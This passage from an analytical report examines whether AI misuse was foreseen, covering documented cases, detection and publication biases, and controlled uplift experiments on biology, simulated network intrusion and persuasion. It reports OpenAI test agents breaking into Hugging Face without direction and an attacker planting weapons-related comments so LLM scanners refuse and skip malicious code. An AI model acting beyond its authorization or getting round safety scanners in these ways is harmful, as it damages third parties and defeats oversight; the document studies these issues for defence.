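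Whether this counts as misuse is open to dispute. Developers routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) noted that the line between illicit copying and standard industry practice is unclear. The laboratories had not publicly answered the accusation when TechInformed reported it. The 2018 list included sending a model many inputs and studying its outputs to work out its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Distillation, by contrast, copies much of a model's ability without recovering those numbers.

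The table gives an early published case for each kind of misuse. Unpublished or less well-known cases may be older.

| Kind of misuse | Earliest forecast found | Early documented case | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing written with AI | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | NCSC, January 2024, described it as already happening but named no case | Close |
| Scam chatbots that win trust over long conversations | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | "Date Bait", February 2026 | Close |
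| Automated propaganda | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Five operations reported by OpenAI, May 2024 | Close in method, though audiences were small |
| Finding unknown flaws and writing exploits | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Zero-day reported by Google, May 2026 | Close, if Google is right about AI's role |
| Agentic intrusion | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | GTG-2002 extortion, August 2025 | Close in outline, loose in detail |
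| Malware that queries a model while running | Brundage and colleagues, 2018, in part | MalTerminal, written before November 2023; PROMPTSTEAL in use by 2025 | Loose |
| Theft of paid AI access | None found | Sysdig, May 2024 | None, except as theft of computing power |
| Mass copying of outputs to train a rival | Brundage and colleagues, 2018, as the extraction of parameters | Anthropic's accusation, February 2026 | Partial |

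Of the recorded misuses, propaganda came with the most warning and the theft of AI access with the least. OpenAI's staff were preparing for propaganda in 2020, and by January 2023 it was the subject of a separate report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023).

The second step of the sceptical argument is mostly right for broad kinds of misuse. The rows are examples, so the proportion of close matches among them cannot be applied to misuse in general. A close match also does not show how hard attackers search, because an attacker could spend months arriving at one of the many misuses that Brundage and colleagues had already thought through.

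### The verdict depends on the description

Whether the extortionist GTG-2002's use of AI had been foreseen depends heavily on how the forecast is worded. People had plainly foreseen that criminals would use AI in intrusions. Brundage and colleagues also foresaw some details, expecting AI to choose targets, evade detection and respond creatively when a target's behaviour changed. They separately listed software that estimates how much a victim can pay and software that handles the dialogue with ransomware victims.

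They did not describe combining these pieces as the extortionist did, by having one commercial coding assistant handle everything from the break-in to the ransom notes. A defender might have prepared for each task separately without considering that one person could run all of them at once. The same applies to GTG-1002, whose agents carried out most of each espionage intrusion.

To judge whether misuse was foreseen, it is more useful to ask whether a defender who had read the forecast would have acted differently than whether the forecast gave every detail. No forecaster could have named the 17 organisations or predicted the wording of the ransom notes, and if such details were required, every crime would count as unforeseen. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC warned that AI removes the spelling and grammar mistakes that often give a fraudulent email away. This forecast passes the test for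 phishing, because a company could respond by no longer teaching its staff to rely on such mistakes.

A general warning that criminals will attack AI systems is less useful. A cloud customer who took it seriously in early 2024 might have checked the training data and tested the chatbot with hostile prompts, because people were discussing attacks of those kinds. Neither precaution would have stopped a thief with valid credentials from running up a bill on the customer's account. A spending limit might have, but the customer would not have known from the warning to set one.

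### Why sorting cases cannot reveal a new category

Suppose that in April 2024 an analyst sorts 100 cases into phishing, malware, propaganda and stolen credentials. Three are thefts of AI access that began with stolen cloud credentials, so the analyst reasonably puts them in the last category and reports that every case was of a known kind. Sorting another thousand cases the same way would make the result look stronger, but the analyst would be no more likely to notice that theft of AI access was a new crime.

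To notice it, the analyst would have to compare cases within a category by what the thief wanted, who paid, and which defence would have stopped the theft. The three thefts differ from an ordinary data theft in all three respects. An "other" category helps only if the analyst is willing to use it, and analysts rarely put a case there if it half fits an existing label. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, for example, has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself.

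Forecasters face the same problem when they decide what to cover. OpenAI chose the areas for its GPT-4 tests partly from risks people had already observed, then recruited experts in those areas. It acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that this probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. The NCSC's 2024 assessment explicitly excluded threats to AI tools themselves. That was reasonable for a short document, but Sysdig described the theft of AI access less than four months later.

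The NCSC's 2025 forecast included AI systems as targets. It expected attackers to improve existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", which is close to what sceptics say. But it also called AI systems connected to a company's data and other technology an "additional threat vector" that attackers would almost certainly exploit. These two main statements on novelty are consistent if the first is about AI as the attacker's tool and the second about AI as the target. Quoting only the first leaves out the part of the forecast where new openings for attackers were most likely. The agency also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

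### How hindsight improves a forecast

People who know what happened tend to read old forecasts generously. The 2018 line about AI that responds creatively to a target's behaviour now sounds like a description of Claude Code, but the accompanying scenario, WannaLaugh, involved neural networks that improve fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs. The scenario did not include anyone lying to a chatbot about being a security tester.

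A long list of predictions is also likely to include some that come true. A reader who remembers the phishing and forgets the bomb-carrying robot will think the 2018 forecast was more accurate than it was. Some of its items were hardly predictions, because they extended what researchers or attackers were already doing. Automated phishing was a good forecast, but much of the evidence for it was already public. For example, the security firm ZeroFox had built a system that wrote personalised tweets to get people to click on a link.

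Other predictions cannot be checked. Brundage and colleagues cited a survey in which 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within a year. The researchers knew of no publicly documented attack of that kind at the time, but noted that it is hard to tell whether AI, a person or simple automation was behind an attack. The prediction may therefore have come true without anyone being able to confirm it.

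Late discovery can make a forecast look better too. MalTerminal existed by November 2023, but its discovery became public only in 2025. To find it, researchers had to search a year of VirusTotal files for the access keys and prompts embedded in such programs, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*. Anyone who predicted this kind of malware in 2024 would have seemed far-sighted in 2025, although at least one example already existed when they made the prediction. The prediction would still count as foresight under the usual definition, which only requires a forecast to come before the first observation.

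A blind test would guard against some of this. Judges could read the forecast alongside a mix of real cases and plausible invented ones, without knowing which were which, and decide which cases it covered. In a made-up example, they might say it covered 90% of the real cases. If they said it also covered 85% of the invented ones, most of its apparent success would come from its vagueness. If they said it covered only 30% of the invented ones, the forecast would have picked out what attackers went on to do. The test would work best with judges who did not already know the famous cases.

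### Forecasts and working defences

The record gives little reason to assume, as the sceptical argument does, that planning has dealt with the misuse it foresaw. Sysdig described LLMjacking in May 2024, and its *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that model requests in such attacks rose tenfold that July. Part of the rise may reflect closer monitoring, since Sysdig now knew what to look for, but the warning did not end the practice. Two years later, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were still using stolen AI keys to attack organisations.

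In the original thefts, the attackers also used a known flaw to obtain the credentials. It had been in the public catalogue of software flaws since 2021, and a defence existed, but the victim had not applied it. NCSC expected a widening gap between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted attackers and a large proportion that become more vulnerable. One organisation's threat model does not protect another, such as a clinic, that has nobody to install its updates.

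Defenders sometimes also cope well with misuse they did not predict. Malware that queries a model can keep its malicious code out of the file, but it has to contain a prompt and usually an access key. SentinelOne's researchers found they could search for both. The model's developer can also cancel the key, which may disable the malware. PROMPTFLUX also relied on a built-in key, so it would have had the same weakness. Defenders found these weaknesses by examining the programs, so they could respond despite the weak match in the table.

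### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. No malicious user directed the agents, so this was not misuse, but it bears on how complete OpenAI's threat models were. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. It added that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that may not look like a route in when assessed separately. OpenAI already knew of the general danger. In 2023, it had outside testers check whether GPT-4, a far weaker model, could copy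 itself and gather resources without help, and they found it ineffective at both.

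## What detection and publication leave out

The public learns of a case of misuse only if someone detects it and decides to publish it. Skilled people are harder to catch, which makes recorded misuse look simpler than it is. Companies then prefer to publish striking cases, which makes misuse look more advanced. Anthropic's caution that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" addresses only the second effect. Threat reports could lead readers to underestimate or overestimate attackers' skill, depending on which effect is stronger.

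### How 2% becomes 0.2% and then 10%

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model and 20 of them, or 2%, are skilled. The developer catches half of the 980 unskilled people (490) but only 5% of the skilled ones (one person). Its files contain 491 people, of whom one, or about 0.2%, is skilled. An analyst who assumed the files were representative would underestimate the share of skilled users about tenfold.

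Catching more people does not necessarily reduce the error, because the error depends on the ratio between the detection rates for ordinary and skilled users. If the developer doubled both rates, it would catch all 980 ordinary users and two of the skilled ones, and skilled users would still make up 0.2% of those caught. To reduce the error, the developer would have to get better at catching skilled users in particular.

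Luck also affects which users get caught. If each of the 20 skilled users has a 5% chance of getting caught, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the developer catches none of them. An honest analyst would then report that every malicious user in the files was unskilled.

Suppose the developer then publishes ten cases, including the skilled user, because that case is the most interesting, and nine of the others. Skilled users make up 10% of the published cases, five times their true share of 2%. Readers couldn't work out the true share without knowing how the developer chose its cases and how often it catches each kind of user. A developer could estimate its catch rates by having testers pose as attackers and counting how many it bans, but the estimate would cover only the methods the testers had thought of.

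Skilled users can be easier to catch than unskilled ones. A group that runs agents day and night sends a developer far more suspicious traffic than a scammer who asks for translations. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google's analysts expect attackers' agent tools, which now leave many traces, to become stealthier as models improve. If they are right, the record of AI-run intrusions may be more complete today than it will be in a few years.

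### What zero cases can prove

The example below estimates how rare a new method must be if investigators find no cases of it. It uses a sample of 832, the number of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. The finding of no cases is hypothetical, as they did not report such a result.

Suppose an analyst draws 832 accounts at random from all malicious accounts and finds none that used the method. If the true share of accounts using it is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^832, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.36%. Statisticians call that share the 95% upper bound, and dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same figure. The analyst could fairly rule out a method that one account in 100 uses, but not one that one account in 500 uses. Among 10,000 malicious accounts, 36 could still have used the method.

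The bound gets much looser if users of the new method are harder to catch, because the 0.36% applies only to caught accounts. If they are a tenth as likely to be caught as other malicious users, the bound for all malicious accounts rises to about 3.5%. If they are a hundredth as likely, it rises to about 27%. If the developer cannot catch them at all, even a million banned accounts would set no limit on how many of these users there are.

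Real samples are not random for several other reasons. Classifiers and investigators mostly find what they have learned to recognise, so a new method is likely to be under-represented. Guru and colleagues also kept only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Accounts may not be independent either, since one gang may hold dozens. If the 832 accounts belonged to 200 groups, the effective sample size would be 200, and the bound on the share of groups using the method would be about 1.5%. The sample also included only people who had used Claude, so those who avoid it could not appear. Finally, a case of the new method that is in the sample is still missed if the analyst files it under an old label.

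### The "cyber special operations"

Some operations run partly or entirely on models that no developer monitors. The best-documented example is the Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

OpenAI dates the refused request to mid-October 2025. The user wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The six-part plan included emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from fake accounts in the names of foreign residents, accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. At the end of the month, the user brought ChatGPT a status report that closely followed the plan but left out the part about praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

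The status report mentioned a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv in posts from late October onwards, alongside memes that OpenAI's models did not seem to have made. The most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the posts on X typically drew no response. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

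Other reports from the same user described a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". According to one, 300 operators worked on it in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user also claimed that the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm that claim, but found public evidence that matched several of the user's others. For example, the user described operators spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America had reported the same hoax in 2023.

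The part of the operation that OpenAI could not see directly was large but, on this evidence, not very advanced. The user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the hidden activity resembled the activity already on record.

But the user's reports do not fit the idea that attackers search little. They referred to more than 100 tactics. Some were aimed at the platforms' own rules and did not require an advanced model. In one, operators said they had abused a critic called Hui Bo online until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies so that X's automated systems would penalise him. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.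 In another, they forged documents from an American county court to persuade a platform to remove content. The operators did not complete that attempt, but a security official thought it had potential.

### Models inside the victims' own systems

Google suspects that another group, UNC6508, went further and ran its model on its victims' computers. UNC6508 is Google's label for a China-linked espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that the suspected operators installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had broken into. This gave them free computing power and, as SiliconANGLE notes, meant their prompts did not pass through a commercial service that could monitor them.

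This user had no account with an AI developer, so no developer could have banned them. Detection depended largely on the victim's own security staff, who might notice an unexplained server or a rise in costs. Research institutions run heavy computing jobs all the time, so one more could easily go unnoticed.

Attackers who rely on open-weight models usually give up some capability, since the best open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones. Lawfare judged that attackers could not just ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but that such models were speeding up the work of experts. If so, skilled attackers gain the most from unmonitored models, and they are also the most likely to be missing from developers' records.

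### Divided work and stolen accounts

Attackers who want the strongest models can spread their requests among several companies. Another Chinese espionage group used a program called CC Switch to query Claude, Gemini or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Help Net Security. The group asked for exploit scripts, phishing messages and help with errors, and used ordinary security-testing software for other parts of the work. Each developer could see only the requests sent to its own model. The exploit_agent framework used both commercial and local models, Kumari reports, so the commercial developers would have missed part of the operation even if they had pooled their records.

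An attacker who uses stolen access to an AI service looks like the paying customer it was stolen from. Google's analysts found a server running a system called Recon, which organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes demand for such credentials in underground markets.

Victims often discover this kind of theft when the bill arrives. NTN24 reports that Mandiant handled cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that the worst reached $1 million before the victim stopped the abuse. A thief who resells access to hundreds of customers will run up a bill like that quickly. A spy who needs a few dollars' worth of answers a day probably won't, so the cases discovered through bills will mostly involve thieves who use the stolen access heavily.

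Some AI tools sold as private are easier to monitor than their sellers claim. Criminals advertised Xantharox as a custom-built offensive AI, but ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that it ran on open-source tools and public models, including Gemini. At least some of its users' requests therefore reached a company that could monitor them.

Several of the more advanced operations became known because the attackers were careless or unlucky. Google found exploit_agent and Recon on servers that their operators had left exposed. The configuration file for exploit_agent contained a reminder, in Russian, to enter the keys for the models "here, not in the chat". Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. OALABS Research reconstructed his work because it received a copy of his working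 directory from a compromised computer he was using to launch attacks. Careful operators would leave less evidence, and nobody can tell from these cases how many such operators there are.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Companies that publish threat reports also have commercial interests. On 16 November 2026, Google's threat analysts reported the exploit_agent case and also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post promoting a security product that uses Gemini. Worry about automated attacks makes automated defences easier to sell. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* quotes John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, as saying that defenders must embrace such systems or risk falling behind. But Hultquist also said that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, not necessarily using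 entirely new methods, which suggests that Google wasn't only trying to frighten customers.

AI developers have a similar incentive. A story about a model running an espionage campaign also advertises how capable the model is, and banning the spies shows that the company is watching for misuse.

AI companies also have strong reasons to disclose less about misuse, since every published case is evidence that their product helped someone do harm. After Google reported misuse of Gemini in February 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a commentator who argued that Google might be liable for the damage because it knew attackers were exploiting its technology. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and accused it of misleading the public about AI safety. That breach was not misuse, but the lawsuit could still make a company's lawyers wary of publishing reports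 of misuse. However, OpenAI defended itself partly by pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published, so openness may also protect a company.

Some omissions are in the public interest. Google's analysts expected malware from the criminal group UNC6780 to attract imitators because it was publicised, apparently successful and released as open source, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A company that discovered a dangerous new method would have good reason to withhold the details, or the whole case, until defenders were ready. The cases that matter most to the sceptical argument may therefore be among the slowest to appear, even though companies like to publish novel ones.

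It is hard to say which way these incentives push a particular report. OpenAI's conclusion that its models gave attackers no new offensive capability is reassuring about its product. Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers draws attention to the power of AI and the need for safeguards. Either claim could still be true. Statements that a company would rather not make deserve more trust. For example, OpenAI disclosed that an operation its model had refused to plan apparently went ahead anyway.

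A company's choice of cases also affects sources that look independent. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary based on press coverage of Google's September report. The report, the news stories and the OECD entry all rest on the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence.

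### Would the victims notice?

Sceptics can reply that nobody needs to read the prompts to notice a serious attack. If criminals or spies were using AI to cause major harm in new ways, the victims would see the damage and incident responders would investigate it. The lack of reported cases would then be good evidence that such attacks are rare, even if developers can see little of the misuse themselves.

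This reply is strong for attacks that cause obvious damage in one place. Victims notice when a hospital's computers stop working or somebody demands a ransom from a company. Google Threat Intelligence Group can find attacks through Mandiant's investigations, whichever AI model the attackers used and even if they used none.

Counts of zero-days give sceptics some further support, because researchers can count these flaws without knowing whether AI helped find them. NTN24 reports that the number rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. The earlier rise is smaller than one might expect if many attackers were secretly automating the search for new flaws and exploiting what they found. The August figure fits the sceptics' view less well, though a single month could be a fluke, and defenders are also using AI to look for flaws.

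Defenders have also caught attackers using new tricks. Ynet's *גוגל* describes how the group UNC6780 targeted security scanners built on language models by planting comments in its code that contained instructions about making biological or nuclear weapons. When a scanner reached these comments, its safety rules made it refuse to process the file, so the malicious code escaped inspection. This trick would have been pointless before scanners used language models, but Google's analysts still found and reported it.

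The reply is much weaker for attacks that don't disrupt the victim's systems. Some of UNC6508's earlier intrusions, traced back to 2023, went undetected for more than a year. In one, the group used a stolen administrator account to set up email rules, an ordinary office feature, that secretly forwarded selected messages. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to its own browsers and suppressed read receipts so that victims would not notice it copying their conversations.

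A long delay between attack and discovery can leave a method unreported while it is in use, even if every victim eventually finds out. Suppose attackers start using a new method against ten organisations a month, and each victim takes a year to discover the intrusion. By the end of the first year, the attackers have broken into 120 organisations and nobody has reported a case. If analysts then write that the method has never been used in a real attack, they will be wrong through no fault of their own.

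Victims can also misunderstand what they have noticed. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, each company treated the same person as both a helpful researcher and an extortionist. Victims usually find it even harder to tell whether an attacker used AI.

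Many victims have no incident responders to call. Hui Bo could see that X had restricted his account, but he couldn't see the complaints that operators claimed to have filed against him, or who had filed them. A person who loses savings to a scam may go to the police, who will record a fraud but probably never learn which parts of it a model automated. A large harm made up of many small ones can therefore grow for some time before anyone sees it as a single problem.

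Attackers may also have access that they have not yet used. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that, after breaking into an energy company, they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this as the attackers' claim, and they may have been boasting. But if the claim was true and they had kept quiet, customers would have noticed nothing until somebody used that control.

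## Experiments on what models can add to an attack

Threat reports cannot show whether attackers kept to routine uses because the models could do little more to help. Controlled tests are better suited to answering this because testers choose the model, can switch off its safeguards and see everything it does. Some measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Others give a model a task and let it work alone, which shows what the model can do but not how much it would add to a criminal's existing abilities.

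### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of uplift in hands-on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to produce a common laboratory virus that makes cells glow green.

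The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without a model is 6.6%, the result is compatible with a rate with models anywhere from below 2% to about 17%. The trial therefore found no uplift on its main outcome but could not rule out a large one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

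The partial results somewhat favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to about 2.6.

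Transcripts of the conversations suggest the effect may have been small because the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, though they gave usable instructions for growing cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. On computer-based biology problems, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

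These results partly support the explanation that limited capability kept misuse routine, at least for untrained people using mid-2025 models in a laboratory. Few of them could have finished the work even without safeguards. The trial is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, such as those in Anthropic's September 2026 cases, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but it lasted eight weeks, and an attacker could take longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

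### Attacks on simulated networks

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory skills, so a model can attempt all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

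Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

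Ten attempts are too few to be good evidence that Mythos Preview improved between April and May. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. A second practice network, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never did.

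In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. The designers of "Zero Energy" gave it stronger security and did not deliberately leave a way to break in. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

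The models' methods matter more to the sceptical argument than their score. AISI gave them a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, built or repaired their own tools and devised new techniques, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier practice networks. This is much of the work of adversarial search. A person who only names a target puts almost no effort into searching, but the model searches anyway. The third step of the sceptical argument, that attackers search little, could therefore remain true of people but become a poor guide to what their tools will find. However, the models did not invent a new kind of harm, since they were looking for new ways to achieve the old goal of taking over a Windows network.

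### From a practice network to a real company

Success on these practice networks does not show that a model would succeed against a real company. In "The Last Ones", nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. "Zero Energy" had automated protection on its machines but no security team to investigate or respond. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now depend on.

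Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, Help Net Security reports. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That would include the NCSC's own May 2025 forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027.

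An example with invented numbers shows how much a test of this kind leaves out. Suppose a criminal has a 20% chance of getting into a company's network. Once inside, the model has a 90% chance of being able to take control and a 30% chance of doing so before anyone stops it, and the victim then has a 50% chance of paying. The whole attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.7% of the time. A test on a practice network mainly measures the 90%. If an older model could manage only 45%, the newer model would double the test score but raise the overall success rate only from about 1.4% to 2.7%.

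A 2.7% success rate is enough for some attackers. A gang that tries 1,000 companies would collect about 27 payments, and cheap models make that many attempts affordable. A spy who needs one particular ministry's files cannot make up for failure by trying other targets, so the missing obstacles matter more to the spy.

Tests can also understate what an attacker could do. AISI calls its "Zero Energy" results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post. It notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although a person chose the targets and stepped in at important moments in most of the published intrusions.

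### Arguing with champions

Models can do more to persuade people than most of the propagandists in OpenAI's reports asked of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or a model that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

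The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after practising against it and studying what it would have written in their place.

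The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can deliver. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Models held to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. A propagandist may therefore lose little persuasive power by lying.

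The fourth experiment compared the models with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The effects on opinion largely faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they detected no effect on donations.

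These people had agreed to take part and were paid. A covert operation has to find people willing to talk to a stranger for 14 minutes, and most of the propaganda in OpenAI's reports was posts and comments that hardly anyone answered. The small audiences are therefore poor evidence that the models were unpersuasive. They fit Ben Nimmo's view that distribution was the propagandists' main problem.

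Scammers on dating apps have already found people who want to talk. The scammers in Anthropic's GTG-15001 case were using something close to the persuasive ability that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Their technique was routine, even though the AI may be more persuasive than a skilled human. The experiment involved a charity and a one-pound bonus, so it does not show how often an AI can persuade someone to hand over their savings.

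### What the banned accounts could have asked for

The cyber tests help explain why most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to prepare attacks and few used it to move through a victim's network. All the activity took place before AISI reported the first completion of "The Last Ones". AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models of that period, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, which is far shorter than a 20-hour attack.

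Limited model capability cannot be the whole explanation, though. AISI's 16-minute figure is for a model working alone on a small budget. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, which can run commands as well as suggest them. In 2025, the GTG-1002 espionage group used the same tool to run most of each intrusion. The other users had access to a similar tool but did less with it, because they either lacked the skill to direct it or wanted something simpler. Testing the model alone would not show which reason applies.

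AISI's estimates also suggest that what models can add to an attack will change quickly. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The estimates are uncertain at the top end because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models were completing nearly all of them.

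### Why no hackers turned up on Mythos

Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the cyber cases it published in September 2026. If attackers used the most capable models available, we would expect at least a few cases. Their absence could mean that few people had access, the safeguards worked, Anthropic missed the misuse, or attackers were not interested.

Limited access is the simplest explanation for finding no cases involving Mythos Preview. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic studied the model's offensive abilities through Project Glasswing before releasing it to the public. When a model has few users, finding no cases is weak evidence that it is misused less often. Suppose a developer normally catches one hacker for every 10,000 accounts. If only 5,000 accounts could use a new model, the developer would expect half a case and would have about a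 61% chance of finding none, even if misuse were just as common. Limited access does not explain everything, however. Anthropic made an exception for one case, in which somebody used a model of this class for illicit distillation.

There is also some evidence for the safeguards. Anthropic says that on its most capable models it automatically blocks requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, and sends riskier work with legitimate uses through a programme that verifies security professionals. It also says the safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work, but this is a developer's judgement of its own product. If blocked hackers switched to weaker models, as the bird flu researcher did, the safeguards would have only moved some of the misuse to other models.

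Lack of interest is unlikely to be a general explanation, since GTG-50020 tried persistently to reach an unreleased Claude model. But many other criminals may be satisfied with the models they have, because translating a scam or fixing a script does not require the strongest one.

Anthropic could separate these explanations by publishing how many people had access to each model and how many cyber requests it blocked. Many blocked requests from people who then tried another model would suggest that safeguards were responsible. If there were very few requests of any kind, limited access or lack of interest would be more likely. Stronger evidence would come from giving many more users access while keeping the safeguards the same. If misuse then appeared, limited access was probably the main reason it hadn't appeared earlier.

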